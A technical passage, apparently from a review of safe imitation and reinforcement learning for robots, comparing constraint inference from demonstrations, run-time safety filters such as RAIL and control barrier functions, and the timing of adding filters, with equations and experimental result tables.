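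Relabelling keeps each recorded situation but replaces the action with a permitted one, for example by capping the speed at the limit. The rest of the recording still follows from the original action. A car that had kept to the limit would have been further back a few seconds later, perhaps facing a different gap in the traffic, and the recording doesn't show what to do there. This hardly matters for small corrections, but for large ones somebody has to supply the right actions from the new position, as a demonstrator does in DAgger.

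### Learning from demonstrations marked unsafe

Deletion also wastes information, since a bad demonstration shows what to avoid. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a small set of episodes marked as undesirable and a large unmarked set that contains both good and bad ones. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) also uses marked episodes, without a label for each step. It first trains a cost model to estimate how likely a piece of behaviour is to be undesirable, then trains a policy to solve a constrained Markov decision process with that estimate as the cost. Training uses only recordings, so the policy never has to try anything dangerous during it. The approach suits rules that people can recognise more easily than they can write down.

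The learned cost depends on what distinguishes the marked episodes from the others. If they all come from one hurried operator, the program may learn to penalise that operator's style. If people succeed by breaking the rule, the marked episodes are also the efficient ones, and the program may learn to penalise efficiency. A label on a whole episode doesn't separate the shove that broke the rule from the quick, direct reach that came before it. To separate the two, the collection needs some marked episodes that are slow and some acceptable ones that are fast.

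### Inferring the constraint

A more ambitious approach is to infer an unknown constraint from what the demonstrators avoided. If people carrying cans across a room always walk around one patch of floor, even though crossing it would be shorter, there is probably a reason to stay off that patch.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The user has to supply the demonstrator's cost function, such as the length of the path, and a model of how the machine moves. For each demonstration, the program samples other trajectories that do the same task at a lower cost and satisfy all the known limits. An optimal demonstrator would have chosen a cheaper trajectory if the unknown constraint had permitted it, so every one of these samples must break that constraint somewhere. The program then divides the space into cells and looks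 for a label O(z) for each cell z, with 1 for forbidden and 0 for safe, such that

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z)\ \ge\ 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory. In words, demonstrators never enter a forbidden cell, and each cheaper trajectory enters at least one.

The demonstrators don't have to be perfectly efficient. Suppose that each demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the lowest-cost permitted trajectory. Any trajectory that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ then costs less than every permitted one, so it must break the constraint. But this method can't detect a rule that the demonstrators had no reason to break. If no shortcut crosses the patch of floor, people might stay off it even if they were allowed to cross it.

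An inferred constraint can also forbid too much. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) search for the constraint that best separates the demonstrator from policies that earn more reward. They explain that with only one task, this search tends to forbid everything the demonstrator happened not to do. They therefore use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. For example, someone making toast never opens the dishwasher, but someone clearing up does, so the constraint can't forbid opening it. It can still forbid breaking plates, which neither person does.

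All this assumes that the demonstrators obey the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this assumption in its description of the problem. In Chou and colleagues' equations, a single violating demonstration sets O(z) to 0 in every cell it crosses, including the forbidden ones. Suppose the true rule is to halt completely at a stop sign, but some drivers roll across the line at up to 3 mph. The program would infer a limit of about 3 mph instead of the true rule, even if most drivers halted, because the equations don't weigh one demonstration against another. The equations can also become impossible to satisfy if the demonstrators have between them crossed every cell of a trajectory that scores better on the task than a demonstration, because all its cells then count as safe while at least one must be forbidden.

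Kim, Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for a single task weakens in a different way when the demonstrator breaks the constraint. With enough rounds of training, their method finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the demonstrator did. This is a strong guarantee if the demonstrator never broke the constraint. If the demonstrator's violation cost averages 0.1 per episode, the policy's may average 0.1 too. The version for several tasks starts by discarding every candidate constraint whose average limit the demonstrators exceeded in any task, so violations in one task can eliminate the true constraint before the search begins.

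*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mixed random actions into the demonstrators' behaviour so that some demonstrations broke the true constraint. As these violations increased, the learned policies broke the constraint significantly more often and earned less reward while staying within it. The paper leaves open how to design a robust method. Random actions are also a fairly mild test, because the violations they produce have no purpose. Drivers who speed all err in the same direction for much the same reason, so collecting more of their recordings won't average out the error.

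Some methods relax the assumptions. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers a soft constraint, which allows occasional violations in the demonstrations but can't replace a hard constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) allows the demonstrators to pursue different goals and separates their individual preferences from the constraints they share. That should help when some demonstrators hurry and others don't. But if they all speed, the speed limit isn't one of the constraints they share.

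### Forty careful demonstrations

Even demonstrations that never break the constraint may not be enough, as an experiment with human demonstrators shows. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The safety cost, which adds up violations over an episode, was zero in every demonstration.

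The researchers then trained several methods on these recordings without telling them the constraint. VICRL infers a constraint and trains a policy to obey it. SAC-GAIL learns to imitate the demonstrations by earning reward for similar behaviour. The researchers' method, SafeQIL, estimates how closely each situation resembles the demonstrated ones, and replaces more of the task reward with a penalty as the resemblance falls. All three could also practise in the simulator. SAC, included for comparison, is ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward, without the constraint. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, for three of the tasks.

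| | Reaching goals | Circling within boundaries | Pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 |
| SAC | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 |

SAC got more reward than the human demonstrators in all three tasks, so breaking the constraints could increase a policy's reward. Constraint inference worked best in the circling task, where the only hazards are boundaries. VICRL got slightly more reward than the demonstrators there, at a cost of 5.5. In the goal task, which has several obstacles, VICRL's average cost was higher than that of SAC, which was trained without regard to safety. The averages come from only three training seeds, and some vary widely. For example, SafeQIL's cost of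 70.1 in the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

The human scores also show how much of the loss was avoidable. In the button task, people scored 14.1 without violating the constraint, so a policy that satisfies the constraint can score at least about that much. Every method that learned from their demonstrations averaged less than 1 and still violated the constraint.

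## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

In Papadopoulos and Vouros's experiment, policies trained on 40 flawless demonstrations still broke the constraint. A safety filter can stop such violations without changing the policy, because it checks each planned movement before the robot makes it. Somebody has to write the constraint down, and the system needs the obstacles' positions, but the constraint can be one that the demonstrators didn't know about and the policy wasn't trained on.

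### How a filter decides

Jung and colleagues built RAIL, short for Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning, to find out what a hard constraint does to an imitation policy's performance. Their policies plan 32 actions at a time. The robot carries out only the first 8 or 16 of them, a segment, before the policy plans again. While the robot is still moving through one segment, the program prepares the next:

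1. It predicts where the robot will be when the current segment ends, and the policy proposes a plan from there.
2. The filter computes all the space that the robot would sweep through during the first segment of that plan.
3. It checks whether this space overlaps an obstacle.
4. If there is no overlap, a separate backup planner looks for a safe stop, a braking movement that begins where the segment ends and hits nothing.
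5. If the planner finds one, the robot carries out the segment and the program stores the stop for later. If step 3 or step 4 fails, the robot carries out the stop stored in the previous round.

The fourth step extends the protection beyond the current segment. Suppose an arm is moving fast and its next segment would end 2 cm from a wine glass. A simple collision check would approve the segment because it touches nothing, but the arm can't brake within 2 cm, so in the next round every option would break the glass. RAIL rejects the segment because no safe stop follows it. The robot starts with a safe stop available and every approved segment comes with another, so it always has one.

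The second step has to cover the movement between commands. The program divides a segment into short intervals of length δ. A joint at angle q, turning at speed v with acceleration of at most a, stays within δ|v| + ½aδ² of q throughout the interval. The program uses these ranges to build a region containing every position each part of the arm could occupy. The region is slightly too large, so the filter may reject a safe plan, but it should never approve an unsafe one.

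That "never" depends on several assumptions. Jung and colleagues estimated the largest acceleration from the demonstrations and added a small margin. They also assumed that obstacles stay still, and in simulation they gave the filter exact object positions. On a real arm, each round of planning and checking took about 0.42 seconds.

### A maze with a new rule

The first test was a simulated maze in which a small robot has to reach a goal without touching the walls or exceeding a speed limit. Each table cell shows the success rate, the safe success rate and the average number of steps over three seeds of 100 episodes each.

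| | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% / 15% / 278 | 100% / 15% / 470 |
| Diffusion policy with a soft constraint | 100% / 18% / 285 | 100% / 18% / 448 |
| Backup planner alone | 58% / 58% / 692 | 49% / 49% / 921 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% / 97% / 310 | 95% / 95% / 532 |

The 15% is weak evidence of how safe imitation policies usually are, because Jung and colleagues deliberately made the safety rule new to the policy. The training recordings included runs that hit the walls. In the medium maze, imposing the new rule on a policy already good at the task lowered its success rate by three percentage points and added about 11% more steps. The best policy that follows the rule must succeed in at least 97% of episodes, since the filtered policy did, and at most 100%. The unavoidable loss from the rule and the additional loss from imposing it after training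 are therefore each at most three points.

The filter reduced task competence only slightly because a robot that keeps off the walls can still take much the same route to the goal. The backup planner looks only a short distance ahead and often failed to find the way on its own, so the robot relied on the imitation-learned policy for its route and on the filter for safety. The soft constraint, a classifier that steered the policy toward actions it predicted to be safe, raised safe success by only three points.

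### Picking a can in clutter

In the can-picking task, the arm has to reach between objects, so the constraint affects the skill itself. Jung and colleagues tested a diffusion policy and ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), another imitation method that outputs several actions at a time. Each row is an average over five seeds, with 50 episodes per seed.

| | Success | Safe success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
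| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

As described earlier, the filter lowered the diffusion policy's success rate by ten points if unsafe successes count and raised it by ten if they don't. The gain is evidence of skill, because a filter that only stopped every violating episode would have left safe success at 58%. Instead, the filtered policy completed the task safely in roughly another tenth of episodes.

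The filter lowered ACT's success rate by 16 points and its safe success rate by 4. Stopping the episodes that violated the constraint would have kept safe success at 62%, so the filter may have spoiled some attempts that ACT would have completed safely, although 4 points is only about one standard error with 250 episodes. The filtered diffusion policy reached 68% success on the same task, so at most 6 of the 16 points ACT lost were unavoidable. At least 10 came from adding the constraint after imitation learning, or from this way of adding it.

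The diffusion policy seems to have spent its extra steps searching for safe plans. In one episode that Jung and colleagues illustrate, it kept proposing unsafe plans until a safe route to the can passed the check, then repeated the process with the can in its gripper.

It's odd that the unfiltered policies collided at all, because Jung and colleagues describe the 184 training demonstrations as safe and successful. Yet they also say that the policy learned to push the clutter aside, and the diffusion policy was in collision on 27% of its steps. Distribution shift may explain this. The recordings may also have been judged "safe" by a looser standard than the constraint at test time, or the clutter may have been different, since their general set-up allows obstacles that were absent from the training data. Running the filter's collision checker on the 184 recordings would show which explanation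 is right.

### Why some policies gained and others lost

Jung and colleagues also compared policies with different training settings, eight for each method and segment length. The table gives the change in safe success, in percentage points, when they added the filter.

| | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, 8-action segments | +4 | +16 | +9.25 |
| Diffusion policy, 16-action segments | −14 | +10 | +2.25 |
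| ACT, 8-action segments | −4 | +8 | +2.0 |
| ACT, 16-action segments | −18 | +4 | −7.2 |

They observed that the policies that improved were typically not the best performers. One of their two explanations is that the filter makes a policy more cautious, which helps in tight spaces. This fits the diffusion policy, which took nearly twice as many steps with the filter, but not ACT, which took fewer.

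The other explanation is that weaker policies conflict with the filter less often. The maze experiments suggest the opposite, because the filter intervened much more often on a policy from early in training (epoch 50) than on one from late in training (epoch 1,900). But the maze is a different task, and there are no published intervention counts for each can-picking policy, so the explanation remains untested.

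Chance could account for much of the spread. If each policy ran for 50 episodes with the filter and 50 without, as in the main comparison, the measured change would have a standard error of about 10 points. Even if the filter affected all eight policies equally, the highest and lowest changes would then typically be about 28 points apart, and the widest gap in the table is 24. Using the same starting scenes for both runs would reduce this noise. Chance would also make the filter appear to hurt the best performers, because a policy that comes top partly through luck tends to score lower in the next test, with or without a filter.

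The averages are more informative. Both methods did better with short segments, probably because the filter accepts or rejects each segment as a whole, and a longer segment is more likely to include a collision. The diffusion policy did better than ACT at both lengths. A diffusion policy draws its plan at random, so after a rejection the next draw may pass, much like the resampling described earlier. ACT in its usual form returns the same plan for the same input, so an arm that has stopped safely may get the rejected plan again.

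### Choosing the plan and the stop together

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that reduces these conflicts. Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, generate the plan x and the backup stop k as a pair, aiming for the distribution

$$p(x,k)\ \propto\ p_\theta(x)\,p(k)\,V(x,k)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the policy's probability for the plan, p(k) is a starting distribution over stops, and V is zero if the plan and stop together break the constraint and otherwise increases with how well they fit. Each plan is weighted by the policy's probability for it multiplied by how well the available stops suit it. This is close to conditioning the base policy on safety. A diffusion policy builds a plan by removing random noise in stages. At each stage, the method completes a batch of candidate plans, scores them paired with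 candidate stops, and steers toward the pairs that fit. An ordinary filter still checks the result, because steering alone does not guarantee that the plan is safe.

One experiment compared the joint method with RAIL in a maze whose walls had been thickened after training. With a good backup planner, the joint method had 94% safe success and RAIL had 90%, a difference too small to be reliable with 50 runs. The filter intervened on 24% of steps with the joint method and on 52% with RAIL.

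The researchers then restricted the backup planner so that it could accelerate in only some directions. RAIL's safe success fell to 62% with one set of allowed directions and 60% with another, while the joint method reached 76% and 88%. The policy and the rule against hitting walls had not changed, so RAIL's drop of about 30 points came entirely from the worse backup planner. A filtered policy can therefore perform badly even when nothing is wrong with the policy itself. However, the joint method needs more computation and works only if the policy's range of plans already includes some safe ones.

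### Deadlock, oscillation and overcaution

RAIL replaces a whole segment at a time. Many other filters instead make the smallest adjustment that keeps each command safe, using a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. At each moment the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

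where u is the command sent to the robot, u_policy is the command the policy proposed, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes. With α = 10 per second, a gripper 5 cm from a glass may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 cm the limit is 0.1. At the boundary it may not approach at all, though it can still move sideways or away.

These small corrections can leave a robot in deadlock, safe but permanently stuck. Suppose the goal lies behind a wide wall and the policy always heads straight for it. At the wall, the filter removes the forward part of the command and leaves the sideways part, which brings the robot to the point directly opposite the goal. There the command has no sideways part, so the robot stops. A round post is less of a problem, since the slightest offset to one side carries the robot around it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that such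 resting points can attract nearby paths for a large class of controllers, even when the safe region has a simple convex shape. The corrected robot can also circle forever or drift away without limit. In an example from *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the robot had to reach a target inside a disk without leaving it. Two unwanted resting points appeared on the edge, one of which trapped robots that started in a whole region of the disk. Both points disappeared after the underlying controller was trained.

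Oscillation, or chattering, occurs when the policy moves toward the boundary, the filter pushes the robot back, and the policy moves toward the boundary again. According to *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), this can also undermine safety, because the filter's model of the robot may be inaccurate for commands that change so quickly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports that a policy trained without its filter may keep attempting the same unsafe action, which is one argument for training the two together.

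An overcautious filter blocks movements that are safe, or stops the robot when a small correction would be enough. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests this with a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled the sweets. A filter that switches to a backup action when danger is near prevented the spills but often kept the arm from picking up the bag. A barrier filter trained to respond smoothly removed only the unsafe part of the movement, so the arm slid the bag along the table and succeeded more consistently.

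All three problems are easy to miss in a table of results, where they appear only as safe failures or long completion times. Recording how often the filter intervenes, and where the robot was when an episode ran out of time, would help tell them apart.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the cabinet", and return movements. They learn from large collections of demonstrations covering many tasks. Filters suit these models because retraining them is expensive, but the filter must identify from the images which objects are obstacles and which one the robot should pick up.

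In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented AEGIS, which they describe as the first barrier filter for vision-language-action models. A separate vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. The system then encloses that object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. Hu and colleagues also created SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with added obstacles. For the policy π0.5, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. They attribute the higher success rate to fewer collisions, since an obstacle that the arm knocks over may hide or block the target.

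Later tests on the same scenes allow a fuller comparison. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, retested AEGIS alongside their own filter, which protects the whole arm and any object it holds. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to the wrist and forearm. Both report the share of episodes with each outcome. The two tests used different settings, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

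| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues: no filter | 18.3% | 30.8% | 4.8% | 46.1% |
| AEGIS (gripper only) | 54.4% | 13.7% | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| VLPSA (whole arm and held object) | 52.1% | 3.4% | 39.1% | 5.4% |
| Agarwal: no filter | 15.1% | 44.9% | 1.5% | 38.5% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 52.9% | 8.8% | 21.9% | 16.4% |

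In Agarwal's test, the overall success rate rose only from 60.0% to 61.6%, although safe success more than tripled. In both tests, the filters turned many unsafe failures into safe ones. With Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, the robot failed safely in 39% of episodes, so there is still a lot of competence to recover.

Little of that loss seems unavoidable. AEGIS completed 54.4% of episodes safely, while the unfiltered policy completed only 49.1%, safely or not. A policy that matched those safe successes and stopped before every violation would therefore beat the original by at least 5 percentage points, so the unavoidable loss here is negative.

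Results differed greatly between groups of tasks, which the averages don't show. In the group that varies the object to pick up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0% but raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some failures came from attempts to pick up an object that the filter had put off limits. Others happened when the arm was already holding something and needed a long detour, but the policy kept proposing the direct route. A barrier filter checks only the next movement, so it can't plan the detour either.

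Filtering might be expected to hurt long, multi-stage tasks most, because each correction can take the robot further from the situations in its demonstrations. In Hu and colleagues' main test, success on these tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. They saw it push the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as unusually high above the table, from which the policy did not recover. Wilkinson and colleagues retested AEGIS, but they changed the success criteria, ran the controllers faster and specified the obstacle for the filter. In their test, success on long tasks rose from 39.5% to 45.0% with the filter, so filtering doesn't always reduce it.

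Task success also depends on how a filter identifies obstacles. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, by Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses the policy's internal attention signals to estimate which object the robot is heading for, then treats everything else as an obstacle. If the estimate is uncertain, it treats the target as an obstacle too. On long tasks with a fixed obstacle in the robot's path, this filter lowered success from 47% to 35%, while success was 48% with a simpler filter that was given the true obstacle. But the simpler filter fixed the obstacle's position at the start and did much worse when obstacles moved. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also found that filters given exact obstacle positions preserved task success better than filters that had to infer them from images.

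Designers must also decide what happens when no safe command exists. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, which can end the task. Agarwal's filter lets the policy's original command through, so in practice it doesn't enforce a hard constraint. With moving obstacles, it reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes and raised safe success from 29.4% to 50.4%. Agarwal suggests that the policy recovers poorly because it sends ten commands at a time and can't adjust to the filter's corrections until the next ten.

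If unfamiliar positions cause the failures, a filter that never pushes the robot off its planned path should do better. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) tested this with a filter that could only slow or stop the arm along the path the policy had chosen. The policy received no information about speed, so a slow arm would not look unfamiliar to it. On a real robot sorting blocks beside a person, the policy succeeded in 77% of 30 runs without a filter, 80% with the braking filter and 43% with a barrier filter that pushed the arm aside. Recorded paths showed that the barrier filter often moved the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations. The braking filter also worked with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, which succeeded at taking blocks from a person's hand 80% of the time with the filter and 77% without it.

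Their simulations show how easy it is to blame a filter for losses it didn't cause. Average success was 91% with the original controller and about 70% with the braking filter. But it was also 70% when they installed the new control system and switched off the safety checks, so almost the whole loss came from converting the policy's commands into joint movements.

Braking works best when the obstacle will eventually move, as a person's hand does after a few seconds. An arm that can only slow down would wait indefinitely in front of a fixed obstacle such as a wine glass. Fixed obstacles require a new path, and Römer and colleagues leave them to future work.

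## Training with the constraint in place, compared with adding it at the end

The braking filter that Römer and colleagues tested preserved task success by keeping the arm on a path the policy had already learned. A designer can also train the policy with the filter on, so that it learns to handle the positions the filter pushes it into. This takes more computation, because the filter has to run throughout training. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much competence a policy loses when the constraint is added after training. In theory the loss can be very large, and in experiments it has ranged from almost none to most of the policy's competence.

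### Linear and quadratic error

Geiger and Straehle compared a policy trained with a filter to one trained without it and given the same filter afterwards. Suppose the demonstrator has a cost for each situation, which the learner never sees, and let c_max be the largest such cost. Let v_D, v_in and v_late be the expected total costs over an episode of T steps for the demonstrator, the policy trained with the filter, and the policy given the filter after training, respectively.

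Let ε measure how closely each policy matched the demonstrator by the end of its own training. It is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the situations and actions that the policy produces over an episode and those that the demonstrator produces. Then

$$|v_{\text{in}}-v_D|\ \le\ 2\varepsilon T\,c_{\max}\qquad\text{and}\qquad |v_{\text{late}}-v_D|\ \le\ \frac{4\varepsilon}{\nu}\,T^2\,c_{\max}$$

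where ν is the share of time that the demonstrator spends in the least visited of its situations. The first bound grows linearly with the length of the episode and the second grows quadratically.

The linear bound follows almost immediately. If a policy spends nearly all its time in states the demonstrator would visit, and acts there as the demonstrator would, it does only slightly worse than the demonstrator per step, and over T steps the difference adds up to T times that amount. The policy trained with the filter achieved this match while the filter was running, so the match still holds when the filter runs in use. The other policy was trained without the filter, so its match gives no information about the states where the filter might send it.

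An upper bound alone does not show that adding a filter late does any harm, and this one is often too loose to be useful. No policy can lose more than T·c_max, but with a thousand equally visited situations and 100 steps, the quadratic bound exceeds that maximum unless ε is below 0.0000025. To show that harm can occur, Geiger and Straehle also constructed a case in which the error is at least a fixed multiple of εT²·c_max until it reaches the scale of T·c_max.

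In one example, a car follows another car on a highway. The demonstrator always keeps the same speed and distance. The imitator does the same, except that at each step it has a small probability δ of accelerating by mistake. This first brings it closer to the car in front but still at a safe distance, and then its extra speed carries it into an unsafe position. The imitator made this mistake often enough during training to learn how to drop back, so it always returns to its original following distance.

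Now suppose we add a filter that blocks the move into the unsafe position. After the mistaken acceleration, the only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. The imitator never drove on the strip in training and has no data on how to rejoin the lane, so it stays there for the rest of the episode.

With δ at one in a thousand, the unfiltered imitator is out of place for an average of 0.3 steps in a 100-step episode, while the filtered one is out of place for 4.9. In a 1,000-step episode, the averages rise to 3 and 368, which are about 10 and 75 times higher. All of this loss is avoidable, because the demonstrator's own driving already satisfies the constraint.

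The example depends on the car getting stuck on the side strip. If the car could rejoin the lane within a few steps, its error would grow only linearly, just as the chance to recover limits ordinary imitation errors. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a demonstrator who always acts safely, and a filter that never changes an action the demonstrator would take. Geiger and Straehle note that an unsafe demonstrator would make the difference between the two policies larger.

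The advantage of training with the filter also depends on the policy getting as close to the demonstrator as it would without the filter. If the filter makes learning harder, ε is larger and some of the advantage disappears. The policy also has to act with the filter in place during training. Geiger and Straehle use generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the policy acts in a simulator while a second network learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the policy earns reward for being hard to distinguish. Ordinary behaviour cloning would not have the same benefit even with the filter built in, because it trains only on the recorded situations and would never visit the side strip during training.

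### Highway driving

Geiger and Straehle then tested both timings on drone recordings of real traffic on a straight section of highway. They replaced one driver with the learned policy while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Displacement error is the distance between the policy's car and the real driver's, either averaged over four seconds or measured at the end of that time.

| | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | Crashed or left the road |
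|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.47 | 1.32 | 13% |
| No filter, collisions penalised in training | 0.48 | 1.35 | 22% |
| Filter added at test time | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0% |
| Filter in training and at test time | 0.59 | 1.70 | 0% |

Adding the filter at the end raised the average error by 0.13, and training with it in place raised the error by 0.12. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the constraint, as this filter enforced it, rather than from the timing. A second version of the filter, the one with a rigorous safety guarantee, had an average error of 0.60 when used in training, so it had no advantage on that measure. With a more flexible type of policy, the errors were 0.44 without a filter, 0.59 with one added at the end, and 0.57 or 0.58 with one in training. Geiger and Straehle call the gap "rather narrow" and treat it only as a hint that their worst-case analysis applies to average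 cases.

The theorem describes how error grows over long episodes, but the displacement errors cover only four seconds, which leaves little time for a car to become stuck, so they may understate the effect. A straight highway may also contain few traps like the side strip.

The remaining 0.12 is avoidable in principle, because a policy that copied the recorded drivers perfectly would have no displacement error and would avoid every crash they avoided. The filter adds to the error because it plans for the worst that the cars ahead and alongside could do, which can rule out manoeuvres that real drivers make safely. Like the progress score in nuPlan, displacement error compares the car with a recorded driver, so it can penalise good driving.

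### A drone flying a figure of eight

Timing mattered much more in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). The policies learned by reinforcement learning, so the results concern the timing of a constraint and not the loss of a copied skill. A small drone had to follow a figure of eight while staying inside a box 5% smaller than the figure and within limits on its speed and tilt. The drone cannot trace the whole figure without leaving the box, so some loss of performance is unavoidable.

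They changed training so that the filter corrected the drone's actions, the reward fell in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a position from which the drone could stay safe. The comparison policies trained without any of these changes and received the filter only for evaluation. Some of them lost a fixed amount of reward for each violation during training. The table shows the average return with the filter on during evaluation. Return measures how closely the drone followed the path. The last two rows use the best settings.

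| | Simulation (maximum 250) | Real flights (maximum 375) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at evaluation only | 200.2 | 263.5 |
| Filter at evaluation only, violations penalised in training | 210.3 | 311.7 |
| Filter in training and at evaluation | 214.1 | 316.1 |

In simulation, the policy without a penalty had a return of 222.1 when it flew without the filter, and adding the filter after training lowered that by 21.9 points. The policy trained with the filter reached 214.1 while meeting the constraint, so at most 8.0 of the lost points were unavoidable. At least 13.9 points, almost two thirds of the loss, came from adding the filter late or from the rest of the training procedure.

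A simpler method, penalizing violations, recovered most of that loss. It regained 10.1 of the 13.9 points in simulation, and 48.2 of the 52.6 points between the worst and best methods on the real drone. The policy needed some information about the constraint during training, but it made little difference whether this came from a filter or a penalty. The remaining differences are also uncertain, because the simulated returns vary by about 14 to 17 points across training seeds and starting positions, and each real-world figure comes from only five flights.

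With the filter, only 0.22% of training steps in simulation broke a constraint, compared with 67% for the most compliant of the penalised policies. That difference would matter a great deal if the drone were learning on real hardware. Policies with the filter and safe starting positions also reached a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions than standard training. However, each step took about five times as long to compute. In the more detailed simulator used to prepare for the real flights, the filter increased the time per step by a much smaller proportion, because the simulator itself was slow.

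### Why a filter need not lower the best achievable performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained inside a safety filter can, in principle, perform as well as the best safe policy if the filter is perfect. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in situation s after which the robot can still stay safe indefinitely. A perfect filter φ leaves actions in this set unchanged and replaces any other action with one from the set.

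Let V(s) be the most reward that a policy can expect from situation s onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step, and let s′ be the next situation. A policy that trains inside the filter can propose any action a, but the robot carries out φ(s,a). The best value it can reach satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s,a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It never leaves the set, and it reaches every member because the filter doesn't change safe actions. The equation is therefore the same as

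$$V(s)=\max_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

which defines the best value for a policy that chooses only safe actions. Discounting ensures that the equation has a single solution, so the two best values are equal. The result also covers policies that are slightly worse than the best. If a policy comes within some margin of the best value inside the filter, then it comes within the same margin of the best safe policy when it runs with that filter.

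The proof assumes that every episode starts where the robot can remain safe, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the behaviour of the environment don't change over time. It also assumes a learning algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind. Under these conditions, enough training with the filter in place eliminates the performance loss caused by adding it late. The loss that no safe policy can avoid remains, because the proof compares the trained policy with the best safe policy.

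This result does not cover a frozen imitation policy. The proof assumes a policy that is already close to the best one possible under the filter, and nothing in training without the filter ensures that. In Geiger and Straehle's car example, the filter blocks only what it must, and the best policy under it stays in its lane without losing performance, but the frozen imitator still ends up on the side strip. Even an imitator that trains with the filter is not fully covered if it learns by the adversarial method, because its reward changes as the second network learns.

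The accompanying experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a walled square. With a filter that checked each action by simulating whether the car could escape afterwards, the car broke no constraint during training in any of five runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. The experiments didn't add the filter to any of the comparison policies after training, so they don't measure how much performance those policies would have lost.

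Real filters are rarely perfect. A filter that blocks some safe actions, as the highway filter does, may block the best one, and then training with it cannot achieve the best safe performance. *FAITH* (2026), which trains robots with a learned filter, acknowledges that its filter only approximates the ideal, so the equivalence may not hold for the deployed robot.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to contests between two robots. In their main example, two four-legged robots race for each other's touchdown line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the filters are perfect, the best strategies within them remain unexploitable as long as the opponent also plays safely. In simulation, their method had a higher win rate than eight other safe-learning methods. They say the benefit depends on using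 the same filter in training and in use.

### Policies that depend on their filter

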